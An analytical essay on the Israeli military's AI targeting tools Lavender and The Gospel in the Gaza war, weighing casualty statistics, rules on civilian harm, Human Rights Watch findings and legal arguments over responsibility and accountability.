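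Other differences affect the comparison in both directions. OCHA's *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel* (2023) reported about 2,700 people missing, many of them possibly dead under rubble. Counting them all as dead would raise the 2023 figure to 0.92 deaths per target. More than 1.5 million people had left their homes, which emptied some buildings in the north and crowded others in the south. "Target" is also a loose unit that covers both a tower block and a rocket launcher in a field. In the first five days, the air force dropped 6,000 bombs on 2,687 targets, an average of more than two each.

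Action on Armed Violence, a British monitoring group, avoided some of these problems by counting only strikes reported to have caused casualties. It found an average of 10.1 civilians killed per strike in 2023, against 2.5 in 2014, according to Common Dreams. The 2023 average is far higher than the deaths per target in the table because it leaves out strikes that hurt nobody. It may also leave out small strikes that nobody reported. In its analysis, published on ReliefWeb, the group cautioned that the true toll would be known only after rescuers had cleared the rubble.

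Deaths within families are further evidence that individual strikes became deadlier. By November 11, 2023, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in the whole 2014 war. That number rose more than fifteenfold, while the overall death toll rose fivefold. Some families may have lost members in several strikes, but one would expect this pattern if the army was bombing many more houses full of people.

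The 2021 war is the most useful evidence about the tools' effect, because the army was already using AI to produce targets but under stricter rules. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said that a new system had generated 100 targets a day during that war, whereas analysts had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza. The army also used a version of the software that ranks people. Yet it killed far fewer people per target than in 2023, partly because it emptied towers before destroying them. Automated target production alone therefore did not cause deaths on the scale of 2023.

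The 2021 war is an imperfect test because it was short, the software may have improved afterwards, and officers had not yet used it to mark tens of thousands of junior operatives. The output Kochavi described also suggests how much the wider definition of a target mattered. At 100 targets a day, the system would have produced 3,500 in 35 days, less than a quarter of the number struck in 2023. The rest had to come from the existing target bank, faster software, more staff or looser criteria. Looser criteria clearly accounted for some of them, given the surge in power targets.

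### The order of events

Commanders raised the limit on how many civilians a strike could endanger on October 7, but the army reportedly gave sweeping approval to the AI tool Lavender's target lists about two weeks later. The military struck about 537 targets a day in the first five days of the war and about 410 a day over the next 30, whereas the pace should have risen in late October if that approval had driven the bombing.

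The deaths of women and children show no jump either. By the 14th day of fighting, according to +972 Magazine, Gaza's authorities had counted 1,903 dead children and about 1,000 dead women, or roughly 207 a day. The totals that OCHA published for November 10 imply about 220 a day over the next three weeks. Late recovery of bodies, the evacuation of the north and the ground invasion could hide a change, and strikes on people Lavender listed may have replaced other strikes. Still, the heavy killing of civilians clearly began before the reported approval. Officer E.'s recollection that the mass bombing of junior operatives lasted only a week or two also supports this, though other officers remembered a later expansion.

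This doesn't rule out a role for the tools, because automation began before the approval. By then The Gospel was reportedly recommending family homes as targets, Lavender was an auxiliary tool, and officers were tracking several thousand people. The timing weakens the claim that unchecked use of Lavender set off the bombing, but gives little indication of how many early targets came from software.

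The best evidence that the tools mattered is that the air force did not run out of targets in 2023. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that when it struck 100 to 200 targets a day in earlier wars, it had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days, yet kept up a far higher pace for weeks. Earlier that year, a senior officer in charge of the bank had told The Jerusalem Post that AI let the army generate targets faster than it attacked them. The wider target list also helped, but officers could hardly have filled it by hand at that speed.

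The later tightening of the rules is more puzzling, because deaths per munition rose after the army lowered the ceiling. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, when about 14,800 people died, or about one death for every two munitions. It fired fewer munitions over the next eight months combined, according to Kingsley, yet the reported toll rose from about 16,000 in December 2023 to 35,000 in May 2024. Ground fighting and late registration of deaths may explain much of the higher ratio, but the formal ceiling alone is evidently a poor predictor of the toll.

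### How targets and rules drove each other

The decision to strike every member of Hamas's armed wing made the target list too long to research by hand, which created the need for automation. "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy," B. told Abraham.

Abraham's sources said that the fixed ceilings saved officers time in working through the longer list, because nobody had to weigh the value of each junior militant against the civilians around him. The IDF denies this. If the sources are right, the rules increased the number of strikes as well as the deaths in each.

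When targets ran short, officers lowered the Lavender threshold or added names to the tracking system. People made these choices, but the software made them easy to carry out. One officer added about 1,200 men in a day, which would have been impossible if the officer had needed to research each one.

The army's measures of success added to the pressure. A source in the Targets Administrative Division, a unit set up in 2019 to speed up target production with AI, told +972 Magazine that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Soon after October 7, Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, began sending subordinates a daily graph of militants killed, called the "war dashboard". One source compared it to watching a football game, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former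 military ombudsman, said that such measures led officers to lie about how many militants they had killed.

Demand for strikes may also have influenced the ceiling. B. remembered a limit of five, and commanders may have raised it because it made attacks difficult. B. gave no reason for the increase, so this is the least certain part of the account.

### The death toll and the civilian share

By December 5, 2026, the toll had reached 74,812, according to medical sources quoted in *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026), a report by the official Palestinian news agency, WAFA. Thousands of bodies remained under rubble or in the streets. The figure covers deaths from ground fighting as well as airstrikes, and includes people killed since a ceasefire took effect in October 2025. Business Standard's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza war rises above 74,000 since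 war began* (2026) cites the health ministry, whose records UN agencies regard as generally reliable, as saying that women and children make up around half of the dead.

The total death toll is less contested than it was. In January 2026, Reuters (2026) cited Israeli media reports that the military had accepted a figure of about 70,000. A military spokesman responded that the reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*. Arab News' *Israeli military accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s toll of conflict deaths* (2026) reported that an Israeli official had said the split between civilians and militants was still under review.

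The main dispute is over how many of the dead were civilians and how many were militants. In December 2023, an Israeli military spokesman said two civilians had been killed for each militant, which would mean about 67 percent of the dead were civilians. In May 2024, Netanyahu said the ratio was closer to one to one. Crawford (2025), a scholar at Oxford, notes that Netanyahu called claims that up to 70 percent of the dead were civilians "outrageous".

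In 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian obtained figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, it listed 7,330 as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If the database had captured every militant killed, at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians.

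The intelligence sources acknowledged that the database was incomplete. It left out fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. These omissions would overstate the civilian share of deaths, but the ministry's toll was probably also too low, which would understate it. The military did not dispute the figures when first asked, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

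The higher Israeli counts of dead militants rest on weaker evidence. Sources said a figure of 17,000 came from an estimate by the army's Southern Command that was not based on a list of names. One battalion recorded about 100 people it had killed as "terrorists", though one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. Even if the largest claim, 23,000 militants killed by June 2025, were correct, about 57 percent of the people counted in the May toll would be civilians.

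Yagil Levy, a sociologist at the Open University of Israel, found that civilians made up 61 percent of those killed in air attacks early in this war, against about 40 percent in three earlier campaigns (The Irish Times, 2023). The raw counts published by The Independent, 4,594 civilians among 6,747 dead, give 68 percent. Levy took the figures for the earlier campaigns from a research center associated with Israeli intelligence, according to the analysis reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians as *The Israeli army has dropped restraint in Gaza*. UN figures for 2021 put the civilian share between 50 and 76 percent, depending on how one counts 66 people of undetermined status. The share may therefore have risen less than in Levy's comparison, even though the number of civilians killed rose enormously.

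The civilian share of deaths also stayed high long after the opening weeks. About 15 of every 16 people Israel killed between March and September 2025 were civilians, according to ACLED conflict-monitoring data reported in The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025). Abraham's sources had said in April 2024 that the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, so a very high civilian share is not by itself evidence that Lavender was the cause.

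### The missing count

Even knowing the exact share of civilians among the dead would reveal little about the software's accuracy. In the worked example, civilians make up 91 percent of the dead when every name is right and 92 percent when one in ten is wrong.

A proper test would need a record, for each strike, of how officers found the target, how many civilians they expected to kill and how many people died. Nobody has published such a record, or a count of deaths by how the target was found. +972 Magazine could not establish how many militants died in strikes on homes.

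Investigators could get the first two items from the military's files but seldom the third, because the army rarely counted the civilian dead. They could try to match strikes to the health ministry's list of names, but that list also has gaps. Hazem Malaka, who survived the bombing of the family's house in Zeitoun, told Kingsley that most of the relatives killed there were never officially recorded as dead because their bodies were still under the concrete.

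## The argument over blaming the technology

Abraham's April 2024 article on Lavender described both an AI system and a permissive policy on civilian deaths, but it attributed thousands of deaths in the first weeks of the war to the AI program's decisions. Commentators focused on the program. Three weeks later, Sophia Goodfriend wrote in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that these commentators had imagined weapons escaping human control and killing at whim. Experts in international law and AI warfare told the magazine that the deaths resulted from concerted human decisions.

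Two of those experts also saw some role for the technology in the killing. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, called it problematic but said that how people used it mattered too, "and those are human decisions". Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, said "the problem isn't with the AI" but with what it lets militaries do, because it gives them a rationale for being more violent and careless. Such a rationale can contribute to deaths even if people make every decision.

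Legal scholars have also sometimes blurred the line between the targeting tools and the rules for using them. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), an article by Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, argues firmly for human responsibility, yet refers to the limit on permissible civilian deaths as "programmed in the system". Abraham's sources said the army had authorized that limit, and Kingsley traced it to a written order.

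In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) attribute roughly 25,000 deaths to strikes on targets that Israel's AI systems identified. Their footnote gives the number of targets struck in the first 27 days and cites reporting on the overall death toll. Neither the number nor the reporting shows how officers found the targets.

### Human Rights Watch's assessment

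In September 2024, Human Rights Watch published a question-and-answer document assessing Lavender, The Gospel, Where's Daddy? and the phone-based system that monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza. It drew on Israeli officials' public statements, press reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and data that the military had put online, apparently by mistake.

Its researchers found the data in May 2024 in the source code of the military's evacuation website. For each of Gaza's 620 blocks, the code listed population figures, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops, a running count of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. The researchers mapped the troop positions and found that they matched the situation in mid-November 2023, when Israel controlled most of northern Gaza but had not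 entered Khan Yunis in the south.

The data appeared to be for monitoring the evacuation and projecting how many civilians an attack would harm, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm their origin or use. Unlike most evidence about the tools, the data did not come from an anonymous witness. If officers did use them to estimate casualties, the estimates were based on population figures that missed a decade of births and house moves.

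Human Rights Watch concluded that positive-unlabeled learning, the technique it believes Lavender uses, is not an adequate basis for deciding who is a lawful target. The algorithm develops its own criteria from data that are probably biased and incomplete, and nobody can properly scrutinize how it reaches a score. A high score also reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian.

This objection is strongest if officers treat the score as proof. An analyst who uses it only to decide whom to investigate can still presume the person is a civilian and check the intelligence on him without understanding how the algorithm produced his score.

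The organization also found phone location data too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. Cell towers give only an approximate position. GPS is often much more accurate, but it cannot show who is carrying the phone.

According to the document, none of the four tools is an autonomous weapon, because a person separately decides on each attack and carries it out. The document also says that the owners, developers and users of such systems are ultimately responsible for how the systems are used.

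Human Rights Watch could not establish how officers used the tools, so it wrote only that the tools "may be" increasing the risk to civilians. Its most serious legal conclusion was also conditional. If soldiers acted on the outputs without enough scrutiny, as the press had reported, and civilians were harmed, Israeli forces would have violated the laws of war and might have committed war crimes.

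### The legal case for looking at people

The laws of war impose duties on people and states. An officer who bombs a house without doing what is practicable to verify the target breaches the duty of precaution, whether the name came from Lavender, an informant or a handwritten list.

The same applies to the civilian-casualty ceiling, because commanders could have allowed 20 civilian deaths per strike without using a computer. The law leaves room for such orders. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) notes that the word "excessive" is undefined and easy to exploit, and that some military manuals offer maximum ratios.

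In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), West Point scholar Michael Schmitt argues that neither The Gospel nor Lavender is inherently unlawful. He writes that both can combine intelligence that an analyst might overlook and update it faster than people could. He adds that, in some circumstances, an army that had such tools and did not use them might even violate its duty to take feasible precautions.

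Schmitt also argues that critics have taken the 20-second check out of context, because a more senior intelligence officer considers the target afterwards, followed by a planning cell that includes legal advisers.

But the planning cell mainly considers weapons, timing and civilian harm. If it treats the target's identity as settled, only the senior intelligence officer is likely to catch a wrong name. Abraham's sources said that when the target was a junior operative, the only check left was on the target's sex. Schmitt acknowledges having no first-hand knowledge of how the Israeli military uses the systems, and analyzes them in the abstract. The article calls the idea that analysts accept the systems' outputs without further assessment "especially troubling".

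Tal Mimran and three co-authors make a similar case for The Gospel in *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), which the Lieber Institute published two months before Lavender became public. They say that a commander must authorize every target and may reject the software's recommendation. But they concede that during intense fighting people will struggle to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and that investigators may find it harder to examine alleged violations when a system cannot explain its output.

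In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, Mimran and Dahan (2024) call Israel unique in its willingness to discuss its military AI openly. But Israel has not disclosed error rates, score thresholds or the number of recommendations that officers rejected, which are the figures needed to judge whether human review worked.

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggested in Opinio Juris that the two accounts can be reconciled. In his view, the military correctly describes how the tools and procedures are meant to work, while the intelligence sources describe what officers did with them under pressure.

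Elliott also questioned whether legal advisers could have reviewed the early targets properly. Elliott estimated that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at any time while the air force struck 36 targets an hour. That leaves about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time for each target, or about 27 minutes using the military's lower count of 2,687 targets in five days. A lawyer could read a prepared file in that time but could hardly re-examine the intelligence behind it.

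In a comment below the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that a lawyer does not have to review every target and well-trained commanders can recognize many legal problems themselves. Cox is probably right about what the law requires. But then the defense that legal advisers catch the software's mistakes applies only to the targets they review.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Lavender and The Gospel could in principle pass a legal review before deployment and still be used unlawfully. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to conduct such reviews of new weapons and methods of warfare, though Israel has not joined the protocol.

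They add that software needs more than one review if it changes after deployment or is put to new uses. Project Maven, an American system, began as a tool for analyzing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. Lavender is a simpler case, since a reviewer who approved it at one score threshold would have learned little about its errors at a lower one.

### Speed, automation bias and engineers

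*AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), Klaudia Klonowska's survey of expert commentary published by the Lieber Institute, divides the debate into two questions. Some experts ask whether people met their legal duties, with or without AI. Others ask whether the software itself interfered with those duties and added to civilian harm. Klonowska wants more research on the software's effects, because treating it as just a replacement for an analyst encourages people to assume that the outcome would have been the same without it.

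One such effect is to shorten the time available for each decision. Bo and Dorsey (2024) argue in *The 'Need' for Speed* that the speed and number of recommendations can make human judgment meaningless even when a person formally approves each one. They also warn of action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. For example, an officer with thousands of names waiting may feel that not acting on them is a failure.

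Much of the Gaza targeting process that Bo and Dorsey describe did not depend on AI. Three of the six steps they identify in Abraham's report are the choice of unguided bombs, the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative, and the much higher limit for a commander. They also say that very fast decisions raise legal concerns whether or not an army uses AI.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in Geneva, rejects a defense that an army might offer: only practicable precautions are required, and little is practicable when targets arrive by the hundred. It argues that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but that an army cannot use a lack of time as an excuse if it chose a method that leaves too little time for verification.

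Commentators disagree about how far Israel created its own time pressure. Its leaders feared a second front in Lebanon, and Hamas was firing rockets. Elliott replied to Cox that Israel had no ground troops in Gaza on October 8, and doubted that all the sites bombed in those days were active rocket launchers. The case for urgency is weakest for strikes on junior operatives asleep at home, because the army could have waited until an analyst had checked their names.

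Human Rights Watch presents the 20-second checks on Lavender's names as an example of automation bias. Some of the testimony fits this explanation. B., for example, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. But automation bias is an error of judgment by someone who is meant to check the machine. According to Abraham's sources, the army already knew of Lavender's errors when it told officers that they did not have to look at the underlying intelligence. Officers who follow such an instruction may know that the machine makes mistakes. Training them to be more skeptical would achieve little unless commanders also gave them the time and authority to reject names.

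Schmitt doubts that automation bias is the only danger, because people in combat often trust their own instincts over a machine, and commanders dislike giving up control. Neither side has published data on how often Israeli officers overruled a recommendation.

Engineers also made decisions that affected who could become a target. Klonowska points out that they chose whose data to label as that of a "Hamas operative", and that someone had to decide whether 90 percent accuracy was good enough. These seemingly technical choices help determine which civilians an army will mistake for fighters. Engineers probably remain involved during a war, since someone must clean and label the new data when a system is updated.

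The military also had warnings about its other software. An internal audit found that some AI systems for processing Arabic failed to understand key slang words and phrases, according to two former senior military leaders quoted in the NZ Herald reprint. Someone then had to decide whether to fix those systems, restrict them or keep using them.

In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that AI targeting is meant to expand the number of targets and does so, and that armies would find restraint difficult even if they cared more about it. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken moral inhibitions against mass violence: people defer to authority, they turn killing into a routine that presents few occasions for moral doubt, and they dehumanize the victims.

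A system that constantly supplies names plausibly makes killing more routine. But in 1973 Kelman had already described how killing becomes routine, so this does not require AI, and commanders ordered the wider target list in Gaza. In Israel's 2021 war, the army also used AI to produce targets but killed far fewer people per target, which is further evidence against the strongest form of the argument that the technology is to blame.

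### Cause, responsibility and remedy

The two sides differ less about the cause of the deaths than their language suggests. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that Israel had explicitly abandoned a more restrictive approach to targeting. HCSS, a Dutch research institute, likewise says in a 2025 policy paper that AI alone did not drive the change in how militaries reason about targets. On the other side, Verfassungsblog accepts that tools like Lavender may make violations more likely, because they flag more people than officers can check. The two sides still disagree about how much the software contributed.

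Verfassungsblog rejects the idea that nobody is liable when AI is used. It argues that programmers must choose training data carefully, commanders must supervise how the system is used, and operators must verify each target. Someone who gives up control over a system cannot use that lack of control as a defense, and giving it up may itself be a violation.

Schmitt notes that the state is also responsible, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Israel would therefore still be responsible for units that relied on Lavender alone, even if, as the military says, that was never its policy.

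Human Rights Watch nevertheless warned of an "accountability gap" in its 2026 briefing, meaning that opaque and classified systems make it harder for victims to obtain redress. The two positions are compatible, since a victim's family may have a good legal claim and no means of proving it. But Mimran and colleagues describe accountability for battlefield mistakes as "virtually nonexistent" with or without advanced technology. Software that recorded each score, threshold and approval time could even help investigators, but only if the army kept and released the records.

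The sharpest disagreement is over what to do. Schmitt wants well-trained analysts who treat the tools as an aid, and Mimran and colleagues favor legal review of new systems. Assaad and Dorsey would build legal requirements into every stage from planning to deployment, and would reject models whose reasoning nobody can examine. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the British campaign group Article 36, also calls for a halt to AI systems that generate targets.

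A moratorium would probably have slowed Israel's production of targets, but it would not have changed the ceiling of 20 civilians, the use of one-ton bombs or the strikes without warning. Its effect would also depend on what counts as the "basis" for a decision. The IDF already says that a listing in Lavender cannot be the sole ground for an attack, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. Human Rights Watch also demands that militaries disclose the role of AI in their use of force, which would make such a claim easier to test.

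Better training and reviews could reduce the number of people wrongly marked as targets, yet do nothing to protect the family of someone the system marked correctly.

### Criminal responsibility

A violation of the laws of war does not automatically make anyone a criminal. War crimes generally require that the accused acted with intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against an officer who honestly believed a faulty list. The threshold is lower for command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty if they should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

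Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts extend this doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Much as commanders must train soldiers, they would have to make sure that developers had designed and tested a system properly. They could face prosecution if they should have known that the system would produce unlawful attacks. The proposal would also count some developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders.

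The analogy between software and a subordinate has serious problems. Command responsibility normally depends on a subordinate's crime, and software cannot form the intent that most war crimes require. A commander cannot punish software either. A developer may have had no authority over the officers who later lowered the threshold. The analogy also risks reviving the idea that the machine makes its own decisions, which Goodfriend's experts had tried to correct.

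Courts may seldom need the analogy for Gaza, because people approved the names and ordered the strikes. If those people committed crimes, their superiors could be liable under existing doctrine. The case is harder if each officer acted in good faith on a list that the leadership had reason to distrust.

For such cases, Scharf and Bazzy suggest another approach, treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators". People would be liable as accessories if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely. This better fits the conduct that Abraham's sources described, and it could cover an engineer who knowingly used civil defense workers as examples of militants. But courts would need to define how much added risk is criminal, since every source of intelligence sometimes leads an army to the wrong person.

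Scharf and Bazzy prefer these changes to strict liability, which would not require proof of a guilty state of mind. They think courts can adapt existing law without entirely new rules. Sowemimo (2026), however, uses the Gaza case to argue that existing legal frameworks are structurally deficient.

The strongest reported evidence of what commanders knew is the army's test of a sample of Lavender's names. A prosecutor would need to show who saw the result before the army approved the lists. The defense could reply that every method of identifying fighters produces some errors, and the army has never published an error rate for the slower checks that Lavender replaced.
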